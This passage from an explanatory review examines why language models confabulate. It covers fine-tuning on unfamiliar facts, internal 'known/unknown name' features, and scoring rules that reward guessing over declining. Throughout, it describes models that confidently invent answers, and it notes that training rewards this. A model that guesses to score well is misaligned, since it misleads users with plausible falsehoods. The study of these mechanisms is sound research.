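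Their results therefore apply to questions about the new Mill Road branch, but not directly to "Is the shop hiring?" Models don't always answer out-of-scope questions with nonsense. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on invented facts, it gave a false but sensible kind of answer to a question about the news.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a question was by giving it to the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, along with a few sample questions and answers. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability of the right letter. A question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which means a probability below about 0.70. For TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short answers, they sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong, so the label covers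 some questions that the model could answer nearly half the time.

### The blind guess

Suppose the shop adds 100 questions about new branches to its training data. The right reply is 9 am for 70 of them and 10 am for the other 30. The pretrained model has no information about these branches, so at first it might divide its probability evenly among ten plausible hours, with an average loss of 2.30. Learning each branch's hour takes many passes over the data, but learning that the answer is usually 9 am is much easier. Assigning a probability of 0.7 to 9 am and 0.3 to 10 am reduces the average loss to 0.61. When a customer asks about Mill Road, which was not among the 100, the model will probably write 9 am.

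In general, the best reply that ignores the question is

P_unf = arg min over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples only. P is a single set of probabilities for the possible replies, L is the loss, and sᵢ is whatever training supplies for example i, either a reply to copy or a rule for rewarding replies. Kang and colleagues call P_unf an intelligent "blind guess". The formula is the one for the optimal constant solution, except that the sum leaves out the familiar examples. Pretraining has already linked those questions to their answers, so the model has a better way to lower its loss on them.

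The hypothesis is that the model learns during fine-tuning to respond to unfamiliar examples with the blind guess, and afterwards gives the same response to new unfamiliar questions.

### Multiple-choice and trivia questions

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. For MMLU, they made half of the fine-tuning examples familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters A to D. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly across all four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C.

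Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model with evenly spread answers moved towards 25 per cent for each letter, and the other model moved towards 50 per cent each for B and C. This happened whichever letter was right, so the B-and-C model tended to give B or C even when the answer to a very unfamiliar question was D.

This result also helps to identify which examples set the default. Across the B-and-C dataset, A and D were each the answer to 12.5 per cent of questions, and B and C to 37.5 per cent each. A model that defaulted to these frequencies would give A and D a combined probability of 25 per cent. Its average loss on the unfamiliar training questions would be 0.98, compared with 0.69 for an even split between B and C.

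Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training labels for TriviaQA. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions, the model's tendency to decline did not depend on how familiar the test question was.

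The random labels rule out a simpler explanation, that the model declined because training had made "I don't know" a common reply. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar. If all 400 "I don't know" labels go to those questions, the model can lower its loss by separating unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. If the labels are assigned at random, about 160 land on unfamiliar questions and 240 on familiar ones. "I don't know" is then the labelled reply to 40 per cent of each group, so separating the groups does not help the model predict when to decline. A developer who wants an assistant to admit ignorance would therefore gain little from adding "I don't know" labels at random, and would need to put them on questions the pretrained model cannot answer.

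Kang and colleagues point out that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. For example, a customer might ask about a new branch of a chain that the model has plenty of information about. The hypothesis does not predict how much of the reply would be a guess.

### Rewards in place of answers

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own replies instead of supplying a reply to copy. The blind guess is then whatever scores best on average over the unfamiliar training questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, which makes a random guess among four letters worth

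0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

When the model also lost 3 points for declining, guessing was the better choice, and it guessed more as the questions became less familiar. When declining scored 0, it declined more instead. The TriviaQA results followed the same pattern. A blind guess at a trivia question is rarely right, but even a 1 per cent chance of being right gives it an expected score of −2.95, slightly better than the −3 for declining.

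Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues had trained these models to decline half the time on MMLU and 40 per cent of the time on TriviaQA. This helped because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. An assistant that has trained on 1,000 answered questions might almost never decline, and so would almost never be rewarded for declining.

The scores often come from another trained network, called a reward model, which also falls back on a default score when an answer is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all correct answers, it gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true, and if those examples were all incorrect, it gave low scores. Undeserved high scores are more harmful because they encourage the language model to invent things. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a cautious reward model on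 the language model's own attempts, which are mostly wrong when the subject is unfamiliar. When the language model was trained with this reward model, 64 per cent of the statements in its short biographies were true, compared with 53 per cent with a standard reward model and 47 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Training on unfamiliar examples can also affect the facts a model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

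The researchers first sorted the questions by what the pretrained model could answer. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Answers from the pretrained model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with every set of samples | 24% |
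| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some random samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 right | 36% |

The model did not know where Benedict is, for example. The right answer was Hubbard County, and the model's attempts included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. These are all places, which is the right kind of answer, even though the model had not yet been fine-tuned.

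Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown examples, and it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had lowered its accuracy a lot. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on a single category.

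| Fine-tuned on | All test questions, early stop (%) | All test questions, 50 passes (%) | Highly known questions, early stop (%) | Highly known questions, 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. The best training examples were those it could answer only some of the time, perhaps because they gave it practice in recalling the answers.

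Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the data is unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by 4.15 percentage points. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell by almost the same amount, from 43.0 per cent at the early stop to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient for unknown examples of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

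Early stopping is therefore an easy protection, and so is leaving out the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know". With half the training examples unknown, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent and did not fall with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so it got 36 per cent of all the questions right instead of 43, while its wrong answers fell from 57 per cent to 22. This is an improvement only if the harm avoided by giving fewer wrong answers outweighs the loss of correct ones.

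A model may also have difficulty using a new fact after learning it. Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on software documentation. It reached up to 80 per cent accuracy on questions like those in its training data, but scored zero on the test that required reasoning with the new information.

### True facts that act like noise

Gekhman and colleagues describe the damage as a form of overfitting, and the curves look like the textbook case. But the unknown facts are true, so if Benedict came up again in new data, the answer would still be Hubbard County. New facts are closer to deterministic noise, since they are fixed but give the model nothing it can use on other questions. The errors also differ from those of the shop's assistant, which applied an accidental link between birthdays and returns to new questions. In PaLM 2-S, much of the harm was to facts the model had before fine-tuning,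 so "forgetting" describes it at least as well as "overfitting".

More data of the same kind does not help either, because a larger collection of isolated new facts gives the model more to memorise and can make it forget more.

### Interference between similar names

Gekhman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the model was learning a habit of giving answers with no basis in its existing knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss of accuracy in three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but concluded that a general habit of this kind was not the main cause. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts held out of the training data peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent when the training data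 contained only known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained a model on invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while training on the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. The training differed only in the names, so a general habit of baseless answering should have lowered accuracy equally in both cases. If the network were running out of capacity, the loss should have grown with the number of facts in both cases.

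In another test, with 10,000 facts, they replaced parts of the invented names with random characters. The second column of the table shows the cosine similarity before fine-tuning between the model's internal activity for these names and for real cities.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
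| Invented names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the network as a memory in which each subject has a direction. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for Greece rises along Bergadena's direction. Other subjects get part of that increase:

change in the score for Greece when the subject is Milan = learning rate × push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

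The model stops placing Milan in Italy when another country's score overtakes Italy's. The new facts push towards many different countries, so their effects partly cancel, and the typical size of the combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts would have about ten times the effect. The theory predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the size of the losses.

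This is strong evidence against a habit that affects all questions equally, but weaker evidence against one tied to a certain form of question, since a model could learn to guess about anything beginning with "Loc_" without changing its answers about real cities. The experiment also concerned facts that the model could lose, while the blind-guess hypothesis is about facts it never had. Both explanations can be right, since the blind guess lowers the loss while the unfamiliar answers are still too hard to memorise, and interference appears once the model has memorised them. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which probably made memorising harder and so favoured the blind guess.

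Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and then penalised the model during later training when its outputs differed from the copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which control how much each token affects the processing of the others, also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model then learned just 1 per cent of the new facts. When the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions with replies, its accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with normal fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. But a model that kept all its old facts could still invent an opening time for Mill Road.

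### Similar wording and the order of training

The damage also depends on how the questions are worded and how the new facts are grouped. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained a small pretrained model on the details of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about people inside and outside that group.

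The harm was greatest when all the training questions of one type, such as those about universities, were about people new to the model. Even a few such questions then did severe damage. When the training data also included university questions about known people, accuracy fell gradually until the new facts dominated. The formula from Gekhman and colleagues depends only on the overall shares of known and unknown examples, so it would not account for this difference. The shop's branch questions would be a bad case because every answer is new to the model.

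Dang and colleagues also varied the wording of reasoning questions. Training on new people reduced performance by 25.6 per cent on the same task, by 16.6 to 18.8 per cent on tasks with similar wording, and by 5.9 to 6.7 per cent on tasks with different wording. Whether the rewording kept the same meaning made little difference. This fits Gekhman's and Kaplan's results, where the damage was greatest close to the new facts, though each study measured closeness differently.

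The order of the training examples also affected accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts first, then on known facts for the last 20 per cent of the training data. Its accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts throughout the training data helped less.

They attribute the damage to attention. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it, and larger shifts generally came with more errors. But one of their results fits this explanation poorly: penalizing changes to the attention layers reduced errors on a set of real-world questions, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that attention patterns stayed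 stable while small models learned about new people, and they reproduced the main pattern of forgetting in a network without attention. The cause may differ between models, or the shift in attention may be a side effect.

Zucchet and colleagues found that their models lost much of their old knowledge within the first few hundred training steps, before they had learned much about the new people. Adding old examples to the training data prevented only part of this loss. Early stopping protected PaLM 2-S because the new facts harmed it late in training, but it would offer little protection against a loss this early.

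### Guesses that do not come from fine-tuning

Language models can also learn to give confident invented answers before any fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues trained models with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each university or employer was, and for a while they gave those same frequencies whoever the person was. As they started to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data, though less confident than about people who were.

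For a person not in the training data, the best output would still have been the overall frequencies, but the models had moved away from them. This may be because everyone in the training data appeared many times and eventually became familiar, so no examples were left to reinforce that output. If so, the default that Kang and colleagues found may depend on some fine-tuning examples still being unfamiliar when training ends.

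The content of a wrong answer can also come from a newly learned fact. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) uses the term priming for when a model learns something new and then applies it in unrelated contexts. For example, if the shop trained its assistant on a text about the Mill Road branch's unusual midnight opening, midnight might turn up in replies about other branches. In experiments with 1,320 texts, the probability of a key word before training predicted the strength of the priming effect, and two changes to the training method reduced the effect by 50 to 95 per cent.

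### Training on what the model can recall

The newest evidence on declining to answer comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They divided the replies in a public set of conversations into single claims, then asked the pretrained Qwen3-4B several questions about each factual claim to test whether it could recall the claim consistently. They used the results to build three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in the share of factual claims that the model already knew, which was 100, 50 or 0 per cent. After fine-tuning, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and compared the claims with Wikipedia.

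| Known claims in training (%) | Biographies declined (of 500) | Supported claims, when the model answered (%) | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 | 2,679 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 | 4,268 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 | 3,680 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but one declined 214 times and the other two hardly ever did. The blind-guess hypothesis would explain this. The answers in the first model's training set contained only known claims, so its training paired unfamiliar material only with refusals. In the other two sets, unfamiliar material also came with confident claims, so refusal was not the typical response to it.

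The comparison has weaknesses. The model that declined most often probably left out the most obscure people, which would raise its share of supported claims without making its remaining biographies better. It also produced far fewer true claims in total. Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one small model and could not keep the number of claims per training answer equal. The results for 50 and 0 per cent were nearly the same, so the benefit did not grow steadily with the share of known claims, although the formula for PaLM 2-S might suggest it would.

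To keep unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning with fewer resources, Becker and colleagues also tried training the model on answers it had generated before fine-tuning. This did not make its biographies more accurate, probably because those answers already contained invented claims, which the model was then trained on as if they were true.

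## How a language model registers that a subject is unfamiliar

When an assistant invents an opening time for the Mill Road branch, its internal activity might be the same as for a branch it has facts about, so nothing could prompt it to decline. Or the activity might differ but have too little influence on the reply. More training data about when to decline could fix the second fault fairly easily, but the first would be much harder to fix.

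### Looking for the signal

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, for example to predict whether the model is about to give a wrong answer. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information needed for the prediction, but the model may not use that information, and the probe may only be picking up the wording of the question.

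A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses one to describe each 2,048-number hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with 50 of 32,768 possible features. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation. This dictionary also missed about half of the variation in the hidden states.

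Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed at Anthropic, trace how features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to a particular output token. Each graph is a detailed but incomplete hypothesis about how the model processes one prompt. Researchers test it by changing a feature while the model is running and checking whether the reply changes. Such an intervention can establish cause and effect, but a very large change may have effects that the feature never has in normal use.

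### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts, such as who directed a film, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

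Each feature's score was how much more often it was active on one kind of name than on the other. A feature active on 80 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.75 as a known-name feature. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers, and some separated known from unknown names in all four subjects. One was active for known names such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

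The researchers then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined some of them, and it declined nearly all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name feature to its hidden states. It declined far fewer when they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction. Adding the known-name feature made the model decline slightly less often, and in one case it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

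Part of the effect seems to come from blocking recall. Some of Gemma's attention heads copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet their features affected whether the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a distinction that pretraining had already produced. Pretraining does seem to produce different representations for frequent names. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a frequent name's full wording could be recovered from the hidden state of its last token, almost as if the name were a single word in the vocabulary, while a less common name's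 could not. The familiarity features may respond to this difference, but neither experiment tested that.

### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A companion study to Ameisen and colleagues' work used attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model from Anthropic. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they instead gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

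In the graph for the apology, sport-related features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active for almost any chat question activated this group, so declining appears to be the default in this model. When the same question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

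Interventions supported most of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unknown-name features alone did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the successful interventions also required strengths far above the features' natural levels.

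The study also traced an invented answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy and inhibited the "can't answer" group. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the default of declining, although the model could not recall a paper he had written. The graphs cover only a few prompts, so they show one way such errors can occur, but not how many occur that way.

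### Whether the model uses these features

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment to check whether the features matter at their natural strengths. The original intervention, which adds a vector about twice as large as the hidden state, raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined from 33 to 79 per cent. Che and Li then changed the unknown-name feature only at the name's last token. Setting it to a high but natural value increased declining by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it higher than any value they had recorded without intervention increased declining by 12 points.

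They also matched each question about an unknown name with one about a known name, and Gemma declined the unknown ones 28 percentage points more often. Copying a feature's value from the unknown question into the known one measures how much of that gap the value can create, and copying in the opposite direction measures how much disappears without it. Che and Li did the same for a broader signal, the difference between the average hidden states for unknown and known names, in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B.

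| Signal | Share of the gap created | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, average difference | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama, average difference | 0.89 | 0.07 |

No single feature had an effect that differed reliably from zero. The average difference had much larger effects, so the problem is probably with the individual features rather than the idea that familiarity affects declining. In Llama, adding the average difference could create nearly the whole gap, but removing it hardly mattered, possibly because other parts of the network carry the same information. Changing one token in one layer can miss such duplicates. Developers can therefore use steering to control declining in Gemma, but the steering results are weak evidence that the model normally relies on the published features.

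Che and Li also cite two other audits from 2026. In one, the direction in the hidden state used to detect invented names could differ from the one used to steer refusals. The other repeated the work in a Qwen model, where steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

### Models that answer by default

Kazei disputes that declining is the default in every model. He tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, including obscure ones about facts that were probably in its training data. The model declined 147 questions, all about events after the training data ended. It declined none of the 296 questions that were not about such events, although it got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Most of the questions about later events mentioned a recent year, and the model seems to have declined because of the date rather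 than because it didn't know the answer.

Kazei found features in Qwen that marked declining but none that marked invented answers, and concluded that the model attempts an answer by default. He searched only one dictionary at one layer, so a feature for invented answers could exist elsewhere. Pushing the hidden state towards declining made 97 per cent of wrong answers begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30 per cent of the replies declined. Most of the others went on to give an answer. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been declining questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

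Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma as a model whose default is to decline. This is a guess based on its behaviour, and a strong response to recent dates could also produce a high rate of declining. Gemma declined only 33 per cent of the time on unknown names, so how often a model declines is weak evidence of which pathway is its default.

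Kazei trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether an answer would be right, and compared them with classifiers that had only the question's text. On a public set of trivia questions, Llama's hidden states improved the prediction by 24.9 percentage points, and Qwen's by 4.4. A Qwen model more than twice the size did little better. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and Kazei suspects that this kind of training explains the gap. If so, fine-tuning affects how clearly the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as whether the model declines to answer. But the models differ in many other ways, and he did not test the explanation by training one model with and without this kind of fine-tuning.

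Newer commercial models also differ in when they decline to answer. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to decline more often when a correct answer was harder to produce. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never declined a question that asked them to supply a fact. Replies alone cannot show whether these smaller Gemini models lack a signal of ignorance or have one that does not affect their answers.

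### A familiar subject and an unknown answer

A model can be familiar with a subject without knowing a particular fact about it. Suppose a model can answer all four questions about a famous film, two of four about a lesser-known one and none of four about an obscure one. It has one familiarity value for each film and declines when that value is below a threshold. If the threshold lets it answer questions about the first two films, it gives six right answers and two wrong ones. If a stricter threshold lets it answer only questions about the famous film, it gives four right answers and no wrong ones, but declines two questions it could have answered. No threshold can separate the two questions it can answer about the lesser-known film from the two it can't, because all four share one familiarity value.

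Ferrando and colleagues' labels partly hide this problem. A film with two right answers and two wrong ones would count as known, and names with a single right answer were discarded. Names in both groups appeared often enough in training for the model to recognise them, but many facts about them did not. A familiarity signal's success in separating famous names from obscure ones is therefore little evidence of how well it works on names like these.

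Familiarity can also depend on which name a question uses for its subject. Che and Li asked the same questions with either a common name or a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its alias "BFP4F" for a video game. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. The feature therefore responds to familiar names but doesn't supply what the model needs to recall the facts.

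A signal that the model knows the answer would have to depend on the whole question, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for one at the end of the prompt. They used an older Gemma chat model and excluded every question the model declined to answer. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, one feature was more active before the wrong answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The feature was also active in news reports about undisclosed or unexplained events, which suggests that it represents missing information in general.

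Such signals are imperfect, but the model's wording can be a worse guide. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared methods that detect false answers by measuring uncertainty. Methods based on internal activity were the best at detecting confabulations (confidently invented answers), and those based on the reply's wording were the worst, because confabulations contain no expression of doubt.

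The question "Is the shop hiring?" contains no unfamiliar name. If the shop has fine-tuned its assistant on many facts about itself, a known-name pathway like the one in Claude would, if anything, encourage an answer. To decline, the assistant would need a signal that it lacks information about vacancies.

### Concepts that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on subjects with no facts to recall. They invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens. A few may still exist somewhere, but a model that explains one in detail is almost certainly making things up.

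They asked some questions without assuming that the concept existed and others as if it did. For invented terms, the table gives the percentage of replies that neither declined nor challenged the question.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where was it discovered?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 72.7 |
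| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 3.6 |

GPT-OSS rarely answered "yes" when asked directly whether an invented term existed, but when asked what the term meant, it gave an explanation more than half the time. The model must have had at least some of the information needed to reject the term, but the form of the second question kept that information from determining the reply. Some of the difference could come from a tendency to answer "no" whenever asked if an odd term exists. Wording can also push a model towards "yes", as it did when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

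Models treat invented concepts much like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. Decline rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. Rare concepts appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and common ones at least 500 times. A developer can therefore use invented concepts to estimate how often a model will answer questions about obscure real ones. The shop, for example, could ask its assistant about branches that don't exist.

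The correlation is between overall rates, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. A model is always right to decline a question about an invented term, but it may have learned the answer to one about a rare real term. Some of the models that declined most often on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also declined more often on common ones. In a small sample of 64 replies in which a model declined, 11 also contained false information about related subjects. The models tested were older than current ones and had no web search, which Jung and Gonen noticed often helps newer products reject invented concepts.

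### Problems that cannot be solved

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between internal signals and replies in five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used maths problems that lacked necessary information or had some other flaw. One problem was a calculation with the symbol ⊗ that didn't define the operation. They told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved and then explain why.

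The weakest model correctly declined 17 per cent of the unsolvable problems, and the strongest declined 54 per cent. In some of the failures, the model made up the missing number and finished the calculation. In others, it kept returning to the problem, sometimes after writing that information was missing, until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the failures that ran out of tokens, the model would have correctly declined if stopped at some earlier point. The models could also often explain what was wrong with a problem, but this is weaker evidence because the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

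The researchers then trained probes on the hidden states during reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80 per cent accuracy. This shows that the hidden states contained relevant information, but not that they did so every time the model wrongly answered, because the figure also covers problems that it correctly declined. The probes may also have detected doubts that the model had already written down. Kazei's comparison with classifiers given only the text would help to show whether they did.

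When the researchers interrupted a run that would later fail, the model answered "I don't know" less often and with less confidence than in runs where it eventually declined to answer. So the models often registered that something was missing, but too weakly or too briefly to stop them from working towards an answer.

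## Why tests and reinforcement learning reward guessing

Internal signs that a model doesn't know an answer affect its replies only if training has rewarded declining more than guessing on the questions that produce those signs. Which option earns more reward depends on the scores for right answers, wrong answers and declining.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

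p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). In an earlier example, 70 of the shop's 100 new branches opened at 9 am, so "9 am" has about a 70 per cent chance of being right for the Mill Road branch. The table compares that guess with a random guess at a stranger's birthday.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays above | Average score for "9 am" | Average score for a random birthday |
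|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | −8.97 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even the birthday guess scores better on average than declining. A test can replace the penalty with credit for declining. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, because adding 3 to each of the scores 1 (correct), 0 ("I don't know") and −3 (wrong) and then dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which ranks any set of models in the same order.

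### What rewards do to the habit of declining

In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks each reply against the known answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model declines a question with probability q and otherwise gives an answer that has a probability p of being right. Its average reward is (1 − q) × p. As the model's score for "I don't know" rises, the average reward changes at the rate

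−q(1 − q) × p

This rate is negative whenever the model has any chance of being right, so training lowers the score for "I don't know". If q is 0.3, the rate is −0.147 for the "9 am" guess and −0.002 for a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right. Training therefore lowers the score most on questions the model usually gets right. This does no harm on those questions, but the model uses the same parameters on questions it can't answer.

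If a wrong answer scores −3, p − 3(1 − p) replaces p in the formula, and the two rates become +0.04 and +0.62. Training now makes the model more likely to decline both questions. But if the model starts by declining only once in a thousand attempts, the second rate shrinks from 0.62 to 0.003, and the model would be very slow to learn to decline. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem with Llama 2 by training it to decline before applying rewards.

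Adding unsolvable problems to the training set does not by itself teach a model to decline. If the grading program gives 0 to every reply to such a problem, including "this can't be solved", training on it makes the model no more likely to decline or to guess.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces hallucinations, which they define as plausible false statements, and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

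Their analysis of pretraining connects writing true statements with recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random. A classifier has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

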